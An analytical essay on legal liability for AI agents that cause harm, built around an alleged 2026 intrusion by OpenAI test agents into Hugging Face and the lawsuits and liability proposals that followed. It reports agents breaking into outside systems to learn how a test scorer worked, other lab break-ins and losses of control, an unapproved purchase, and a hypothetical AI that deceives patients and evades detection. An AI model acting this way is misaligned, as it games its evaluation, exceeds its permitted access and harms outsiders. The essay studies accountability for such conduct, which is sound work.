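The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. Nobody doubts that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, but it is hard to prove that OpenAI knew.

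The words on causing access matter because they let a court consider the company's knowledge and ignore the agent's. But neither company connected the intrusion with OpenAI until 20 July, a week after it ended. Therefore, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group that sued OpenAI in September, alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

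Wilful blindness is hard to prove. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. California courts need not apply the same test to a state statute, but LASST might have to meet a similar one. LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI had suitable monitoring and did not use it in these tests. But staff who wanted to stay ignorant probably would not have rebuilt the package software and reported its flaw to the maker. OpenAI's conduct looks more like a failure to take a known problem seriously, which is closer to negligence or recklessness than to knowledge.

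Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In the same AFP report in The Straits Times, he said that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal codes often call that state of mind knowledge, and define recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk. OpenAI's decision to resume the tests might meet this weaker definition, but that wouldn't help a prosecutor much, because unauthorised access generally requires intent or knowledge. A user who tells an agent to break into a gym's database would be much easier to prosecute than one who asks it for a place in a class.

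### What AB 316 changes

The California statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system over harm that the system allegedly caused. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

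A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that it took reasonable care, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The operator of the booking agent, for example, could not tell a court that it owes nothing because the agent chose to open the administrator page, but it could argue that no careful operator would have expected an agent to do this and that it had tested the agent thoroughly.

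Much of the evidence for these two arguments is the same. An operator that proves its agent did something unprecedented shows both that the agent acted autonomously and that the act was hard to foresee. Judges will have to decide how much of this evidence they can admit without in effect allowing the barred defence. If a court admits all of it, AB 316 would do little more than stop operators from explicitly arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

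Even so, AB 316 settles one point in the philosophical dispute. Matthias reasoned that if nobody could predict or control a machine's action, nobody could justly answer for it. California now bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable simply because the machine acted autonomously, but they can still dispute whether they should have foreseen the risk. This is close to the view that traces responsibility back to the decision to release the system. However, AB 316 does not make the agent an employee or satisfy the knowledge requirement in the computer-crime statutes. A claimant still has to prove every element of an existing claim.

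### Dividing the loss among several defendants

According to Axios, a model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user might share responsibility. If a court finds several of them at fault, it has to decide who pays if one of them cannot.

Suppose the gym loses £100,000. The court puts 60% of the fault on the operator, 30% on the developer and 10% on the gym, which had ignored a notice to install a fix. The operator has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable to the victim for everything except the victim's own share, so the developer pays £90,000 and has a worthless claim against the operator for £60,000. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so the developer pays £30,000 and the gym bears the other £70,000.

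The figures are the same if the operator is solvent but nobody can identify it. The rule for dividing fault therefore also determines who bears the loss when attribution fails. Proportionate liability leaves that loss with the victim, which gives the other defendants less reason to help identify the missing party. Joint and several liability gives a wealthy developer a strong reason to keep records and check who runs its models, but it can make a company with 5% of the fault pay for nearly all the harm. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses and proportionate liability for harms such as pain and suffering, so the gym would get its £90,000 there.

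Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Hugging Face's position would be simpler, because OpenAI was developer, operator and user at once. OpenAI's obvious argument for paying less would be that Hugging Face's own security weaknesses contributed to the harm.

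### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses several of these problems for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive classes software as a product, including AI systems and programs supplied over the internet. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates.

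The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a product. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned during normal use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules address imbalances like the one in July 2026, when only OpenAI had the records that explained what its agents had done.

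Two further provisions suit agents well. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. And a manufacturer cannot reduce its payment even if a third party contributed to the damage, so a developer would still owe the victim the full amount if a defect in its agent let an attacker manipulate it through instructions planted in a web page.

The directive would nevertheless not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of data not used professionally. A family could therefore claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but the gym could not claim for its losses. OpenAI's prototype would probably also fall outside the directive because the company never put it on the market.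 Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is excluded too, although a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for harm caused by its defects. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

A second European Commission proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It was meant to help any kind of victim, including companies, bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by an agent in Europe therefore still depend on each country's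 ordinary rules on fault.

Individuals also depend on national law because a directive does not directly impose duties on private companies. Member states have to write the Product Liability Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the date, a judge can interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Otherwise, a victim may be left with the old rules and a possible claim against the state for the delay.

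### LASST v. OpenAI

Hugging Face has the best claim to compensation over the July intrusion but is not suing for now. Advocacy groups and state governments brought the four court actions, all of which mainly seek orders about future conduct. Their complaints are allegations. The Florida Attorney General, for example, claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief".

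LASST filed the first suit over the intrusion in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group does not believe an AI agent has ever hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. California's computer-crime statute lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data bring a civil claim, so LASST uses a second law, the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice.

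To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to inform regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling gives this argument some support. The court held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI can reply that the intrusion did not injure LASST, because responding to it was part of LASST's mission to hold AI companies to account.

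*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the suit asks for no damages. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law anyway. LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation and bans unfair practices that threaten serious harm. The first part would add little if a court read "knowingly" literally, since OpenAI did not know about the July intrusion while it was happening. The ban on unfair practices could cover the decisions that LASST criticises, such as switching off safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

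OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and, according to the National Law Review (2026), points to its published technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

### Florida's motion for an injunction

On 1 June, before the intrusion, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users and how the company marketed it. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and breaches of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

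On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction in the same case, citing the Hugging Face intrusion and others. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent outsiders. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or marketing it as safe, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Courts usually grant such orders only if the applicant would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing this statute need only show that it is substantially likely to win.

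The motion relies heavily on AI executives' own calls for regulation. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," reads one line quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). These calls show that the executives take the risk seriously, but do not prove that OpenAI broke a Florida consumer law. A judge may also hesitate to halt a company's research nationwide over a complaint about how it sells a chatbot. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. It also said it was willing to work with Florida on industry-wide standards.

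### Four groups against five developers

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's Whitmer is one of their lawyers. The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an order barring further development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The groups also consider these practices a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Public nuisance is an old category of wrong that covers harm to the health,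 safety or comfort of a whole community.

The filing by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cites past incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, but the case rests mostly on future harm. The groups quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, damages after the event would be a poor remedy, which supports an injunction. Because the groups want all five companies to stop, they do not need to show which company's agent would do the damage. But courts normally require a specific unlawful act and a specific threatened injury, and developing a powerful model is not in itself illegal in California.

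Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no response in court from any defendant by 13 November.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. Unlike LASST, the state can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything itself. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges under that law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems. He also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance whose potential harm outweighed its social value.

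Foreseeability is central to the case. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the July intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts alleged losses of control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. Only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, and the total does not show how many there were.

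The nuisance claim is uncertain because American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of the danger, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one in 2021 against a maker of opioid painkillers. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional. It depends on how what OpenAI told the public differed from what its staff knew, so the state can win it without settling whether an agent's intrusion counts as the company's own act.

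Bonta wants an injunction requiring monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could face far larger penalties for any misleading statements to the public than for its agents' actions, because a court could count the statements individually. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based largely on a count of individual communications about its pelvic implants.

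OpenAI replied that the suit seems to target it alone for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That could help OpenAI on the standard of care, since common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, though not conclusive evidence. In 1932 a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them either. The reply could also weaken OpenAI's defense, because if all the leading laboratories had found the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

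### Rulings so far

As of mid-November 2026, no court is known to have decided whether a developer is liable for an intrusion that its agent carried out without instructions. The only reported ruling in these four actions was procedural. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had sent Florida's case back to state court. Florida's motion for an injunction was still pending when the Hindustan Times checked the court records around 12 November.

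All four actions could end without an answer. A judge could find that LASST lacks the right to sue, or that the four groups have not identified an unlawful act. Florida and California could win on their claims about misleading statements alone, and any of the parties could settle. A court is most likely to decide the question if a company hacked by an agent sues for its losses, and by then the developer may find it harder to argue that nobody foresaw such an attack.

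## Proposed rules for harm without provable fault or a known owner

Victims of AI-caused incidents can go uncompensated because they know whose agent did the damage but cannot prove that anyone was careless, or because they never find out whose agent it was. Most proposed rules address the first problem. Only compensation funds and legal personhood for AI systems do much about the second.

### Strict liability and the pet tiger

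Someone whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand can claim compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions. Law professor Gabriel Weil gives this example in *Your AI Breaks It?*. American courts apply the same rule, called strict liability, to activities they regard as "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon activities that can put others at great risk even when done carefully. These include blasting with explosives and crop dusting, and Weil would add developing the most advanced AI models.

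Weil's main evidence is the July intrusion. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he notes that OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and tried to isolate the test, yet its agents still broke into another company. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to show what a careful laboratory would have done. Strict liability would also apply to an unreleased prototype, because it would cover development as well as sale.

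Weil wrote this before OpenAI reported the warnings its staff had received. Those warnings make the intrusion look more like ordinary carelessness, for which a victim can already sue, than a failure despite reasonable care. Anthropic's three break-ins are not a clear example of such a failure either, since a misunderstanding left the test environments unsealed, as Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. In these cases, strict liability would mainly help victims by removing the need to prove carelessness from records that only the developer holds.

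The tiger analogy also fits some parties better than others. Few companies train the most advanced models, but running an agent is becoming common, so the company that runs the booking agent would probably fall outside the category. A keeper is also strictly liable only for harm that comes from the animal's dangerous traits, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger would need a different claim. A legislature would have to define the equivalent traits for AI, which would presumably cover breaking into computers but not quoting the wrong price for a flight.

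Strict liability still requires proof of causation. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) complains that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is so hard to tell whether AI was involved in an accident or caused it. Strict liability would not have helped Hugging Face on 16 July, when it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

### How strict liability limits the activity itself

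Courts in negligence cases examine how carefully someone did something, but rarely whether they should have done it so often, or at all. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

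Suppose the booking company takes every reasonable precaution, but each errand its agent runs still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing £50,000 of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is £5 per errand. The company earns £8 from an urgent errand and £2 from a trivial one. Under a negligence rule, the company pays for none of the damage because it was careful, so it runs both kinds. Under strict liability, it pays for all of the damage, so it gives up the trivial errands, each of which causes £3 more in expected damage than it earns.

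Strict liability also gives the company a reason to invent precautions. Any new safeguard that prevents the damage for less than £5 an errand saves the company money, whereas under negligence it gains nothing from a safeguard that courts do not yet expect. This matters more for AI than for cars because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

The result changes if errands also benefit people who do not pay for them. Suppose each trivial errand saves the gym £4 of staff time. The errand is then worth £6 in total and does £5 of harm, so it should go ahead. Under strict liability, however, the company still loses £3 on it and will stop running such errands. This is one reason the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, which he considers more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings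 to outsiders.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A £4 subsidy would make the trivial errand profitable again. Excusing developers from paying for harm is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it helps most where the risk is greatest. Weil's argument is right in principle, but it requires a government that can measure the benefits and is willing to pay for them, and strict liability would apply even if the subsidy never arrived. The disagreement matters less where developers have cheap ways to reduce risk. OpenAI could have used its existing product monitoring in the July tests, and strict liability would mainly have pushed it to do that rather than give up testing.

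Another worry, from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, is that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies in a 2025 article that strict liability creates no list of requirements to comply with, so a developer has the same incentive in every state. He adds that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still build it after paying for the harm. This reply addresses the cost of compliance better than the position of small developers, because a judgment that a large company can survive could close a small one. Insurance would turn that risk into a regular premium, but insurers have few past incidents from which to calculate it.

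Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection applies to all forms of liability. Developers are the main source of knowledge about what their systems do, and the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Anthropic discovered its break-ins because it chose to search its old test runs. Under strict liability, each discovery would have left it owing compensation, sometimes to a victim that had noticed nothing. Ramakrishnan believes that adjusting the liability rules cannot solve this, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks in advance.

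### Damages for what nearly happened

Ordinary damages reflect the harm that occurred, even if the same failure could easily have been far worse. In a 2024 article, Weil proposes adding punitive damages for the risk of that worse outcome. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which no company could pay for afterwards. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each patient would receive a further $20 million.

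The sum gives the right incentive only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Weil concedes that the size of the risk would be hard to estimate, although a jury would know how the system had failed, which a regulator writing rules beforehand would not. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. They also dislike awards many times larger than the loss, and here the ratio is 200 to 1. The method also doesn't work if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

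Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with stricter requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that doubts a developer's safety claims can charge more or refuse cover, which provides a check if the developer is too optimistic about its own system. He would apply the requirement before public release, from when a company first uses a model internally or even earlier.

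In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that legislatures should credibly announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case arises, because the liability developers expect influences their decisions. The response would be fixed in advance, but it would apply only after a court had heard evidence from both sides and ruled. It would therefore be slower than an automatic penalty but less likely to punish the wrong company.

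### Two narrower rules

Weil helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, and New York legislators have introduced a bill on the same principle. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails and covers its tracks. The user could not have prevented or discovered this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken.

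Under the Rhode Island bill, as Weil's 2025 article describes it, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. Because many civil wrongs depend on a state of mind, a jury that would infer intent from a human's behaviour would presume the same intent in the AI system unless the defendant rebutted the presumption.

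The bill works well when everyone involved can be identified. If neither the gym-goer nor the booking company could have foreseen the break-in, the gym could claim compensation from the model's developer. If the booking company had seen its agent do the same thing in testing, the gym would sue the booking company for negligence instead. But if the gym can identify the model and not the user, it has to prove that a user it cannot find was not at fault. The developer could always suggest that the missing user had asked for the break-in, so the bill would be more useful if it required the developer to prove that.

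Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime or intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. He would also let victims recover for economic loss when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which would remove the main obstacle to the gym's claim for two days' lost trade. This seems the smallest change that would help both the gym and Hugging Face, and it would not make a careful developer pay.

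### AI systems with legal duties

Vicarious liability does not currently cover AI agents, because they owe nobody a duty. A legislature could change this by giving AI systems legal duties. If an agent then broke into a computer while carrying out an assigned task, it would commit a wrong, and vicarious liability would make the company pay. The agent would not need money or a conscience, because the only purpose of its duty would be to make the company liable for the harm.

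Weil illustrates the limits of this idea with a nightclub. The club is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door and breaks his arm, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resembled the rough bouncer because they used unlawful means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set them, a high test score, so OpenAI would probably have been liable under this rule. If training had instead given a model a goal that OpenAI never intended, and the model had broken into Hugging Face to pursue it, the model would have resembled the bouncer who left his post, and OpenAI would probably have owed nothing.

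This is a serious flaw, because many safety researchers most fear an AI system that pursues its own goals. The rule would also make liability depend on the agents' purpose, and the best evidence of that purpose is written reasoning that only the developer holds. A developer would have an incentive to argue that its model had pursued its own goals.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has a version that depends less on the assigned task. As Slabe summarises it, an AI system's conduct should count as the company's own where the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. That would cover an agent that broke a rule while doing useful work, but it might not cover one that had escaped its operator's control and was doing nothing useful for anyone. Strict liability handles that second case better because it does not depend on the agent's goal.

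### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Damages move money from one company to another, and the victim may choose not to seek them. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on repairs instead. Slabe, a former lawyer who researches liability for advanced AI, considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry, but thinks it leaves the public without any finding that the conduct was wrong. A criminal conviction would provide such a finding, and a court could also order the convicted company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

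Slabe's proposed offence follows a 2023 British statute under which a large organisation commits a crime if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under his proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The prosecution would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and acted diligently to prevent such harm.

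Slabe prefers this to treating an AI system's acts as its company's own, because that approach ignores how good the company's safeguards were and still requires a court to find a guilty state of mind somewhere. He also rejects a crime with no defence, because the condemnation in a conviction means little if the company could have shown that it did everything right, and because the threat of conviction could deter beneficial work. In his view, strict liability belongs in civil law and in minor regulatory offences, such as missing a reporting deadline.

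A trial of OpenAI under this offence would have concerned its decision to resume testing on 7 July, which OpenAI would have had to justify in public. However, no one has settled what counts as reasonable precautions against an escaping agent, and a company that guessed wrong would get a criminal record. Slabe replies that a laboratory that takes safety seriously would have little to worry about and that few prosecutions would succeed. But if few would succeed, the offence would also do less to deter careless companies. It also applies only to a defendant that both developed and deployed the system, so the company that ran the booking agent on someone else's model would be exempt even if it had been the careless party.

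### Immunity in exchange for audits

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. One protects developers from lawsuits if they open their practices to scrutiny, which might reduce the secrecy that worries Ramakrishnan.

California's Senate Bill 813, as it stood in May 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit and certify developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against claims for injury and property damage. A federal bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers only when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. The developer would have to publish details of its training data, known failures and safeguards, and the professional would be responsible for any mistake.

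Haykel identifies several weaknesses. Auditors who depend on developers for income may compete by being lenient, and an audit can become obsolete within months. The attorney general may lack the expertise to notice either problem. Developers with the most to hide can decline to take part. The science is also immature. For example, OpenAI had cleared its agent Operator for limited release, with safeguards against unapproved purchases, but Operator still spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

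One response is to give less protection, either by capping damages for certified developers or by blocking only claims from customers who chose to use the product. Under the second option, the gym-goer could not sue the developer, but the gym could, because it never agreed to deal with the agent. That option is the most defensible form of immunity because customers, unlike outsiders, can protect themselves through contracts and by changing supplier.

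### Funds that pay without a culprit

The other alternative is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Few people would go to court over $31.43 of eggs, but a fund with a fixed schedule of payments could settle such a claim quickly. The victim would only have to show that the harm occurred and fell into a covered category. The precedents Haykel cites include no-fault car insurance in twelve American states and the national vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

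A fund could pay even if nobody identified the company behind an agent, but it would still need some evidence that an AI system was involved. Otherwise it would end up insuring against hacking in general. The gym had only a log entry from a rented server, and Lior's point that AI involvement is hard to detect applies here as much as in court.

It may also weaken deterrence. If every developer pays the same levy, adding safeguards saves none of them money. The gyms' ban in the earlier example had the same defect when mistaken findings were as likely as correct ones. In a voluntary scheme, the safest developers would leave to avoid paying for the others. Nobody has good data on how often agents do harm, so nobody knows how large the levy should be. Haykel suggests a federal incident-reporting programme to provide the data, and small trials in areas such as unauthorised payments by financial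 agents.

The best way to preserve deterrence is to combine the fund with liability. America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims promptly when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund on this model would have compensated Hugging Face in July and claimed the money from OpenAI once the source was known. Victims would be paid even if investigators never identified the responsible company, and companies would still have to pay if they were identified.

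### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, address blame rather than compensation. They accept Matthias's claim that an autonomous machine can do harm for which no human is at fault in the usual way. They propose that nobody may switch on such a machine until a person has publicly agreed to answer for whatever it does. They call this a "blank check" because the person accepts responsibility before knowing what harm the machine might do. They first proposed it in 2015 for military robots, with a person of high military or political standing taking responsibility, and now extend it to all robots.

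This is meant to be fair because the person volunteers, so nobody is a scapegoat, and she does so before the outcome is known, when she can still refuse. If she has doubts, she can demand more testing, and if nobody will sign, the machine stays off. Anthropic wrote after its break-ins that it would treat them as if the responsibility were its alone. This may have been admirable, but an offer made afterwards could not have made the tests any safer.

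The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault, and that a person cannot become blameworthy by declaring that she is. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that the signatory would be responsible in name only, because moral responsibility requires a causal connection between a person's decision and its effects. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the machine could not have acted without her signature, and that she knew it might do harm, even if she could not know what kind. This is a good answer, but it relies on the decision to release a risky machine, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp use the same decision to deny that a gap exists. She is to blame for a reckless release whether or not she signed, and it is hard to see how signing makes her deserve punishment for a reasonable one.

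The signature would be more useful for solving the problem of many hands, because investigators would know from the start who had approved the agent. The signer would also have a strong reason to ask questions before approving it. A company could defeat the purpose by paying a junior employee to sign, so the rule would need to specify someone with the power to stop the release. That person might be too cautious and withhold useful machines. Champagne and Tonkens reply that less autonomous machines could provide most or all of the same benefits. That may be true of delivery robots, but it is doubtful for agents sold mainly for their ability to work unsupervised.

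### Holding the AI system itself responsible

In 1386 the town of Falaise dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. Champagne and Tonkens use the case to argue against blaming robots. The spectators may have felt that justice had been done, but the pig understood nothing and its owner went free. Punishment is normally unpleasant for the offender, and Champagne and Tonkens see no reason to think a robot can suffer. Fining a corporation is different, they argue, because the loss eventually reaches people.

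The practical objections to legal personhood for AI agents apply whether or not an AI system can feel. An agent has no assets of its own, so a judgment against it would give the gym nothing. If the law treated the agent as the wrongdoer in place of the company, the company could keep the profits and leave the debts with the agent, which would give developers a reason to welcome that kind of personhood.

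*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defends a limited form of legal personhood for AI agents whose owner has died or cannot be found. It argues that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or any claim to consciousness. The main precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and, if the owners do not appear, sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. Courts developed this procedure because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind foreign companies.

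Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that moves its money to a digital wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. In November, the Linux Foundation launched a project to help trace agents to the people behind them. Neither measure would help if nobody owned Lucy. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute and campaigns on the subject, concedes that no one has documented such an agent but thinks existing technology would allow one. For now, hidden owners are a more pressing problem than ownerless agents.

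The simplest alternative is to require every agent to have a registered owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers this insufficient because some owners will die or disappear anyway. The rule would sometimes fail for that reason, but personhood would fail in many of the same cases. Seizing a ship works because it is valuable, hard to copy and has to enter a port eventually, whereas an agent can leave a copy of itself on another server before a court seizes the first one. A judgment against an agent is therefore worth something only if someone has set money aside or given the agent something it cannot easily replace.

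### Whether a sanction would change the system's behaviour

Removing a faulty agent from service works whether or not the agent understands why, provided that no copies remain. Deterring it is harder, because the agent has to expect the sanction and give weight to avoiding it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems with property rights can be deterred because they have something to lose. But an agent that expects a sanction may try to evade detection instead of behaving better. Most of the agents that joined the attack at Hugging Face responded to a check they expected from the test's scorer by breaking in to find out how the scorer worked.

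An agent also does not automatically learn from a penalty. The models behind most agents do not change during use, so a fine does not affect later behaviour unless someone retrains the model or the agent reads about the fine. Another agent running on the same model may make the same mistake. After a sanction on one agent, a developer can retrain the model to correct all the agents that use it, but an ownerless agent on a rented server has no developer maintaining it.

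Registration would work mainly by exclusion. A registrar would check who runs an agent and what code it uses, and could withdraw its certificate after a violation. Companies that supply the underlying models would refuse to serve uncertified agents. Losing a certificate would matter to a booking agent that has to deal with gyms and banks, and an agent that took this into account might avoid the administrator page. It would matter much less to an agent that runs on a freely downloadable model and steals what it needs.

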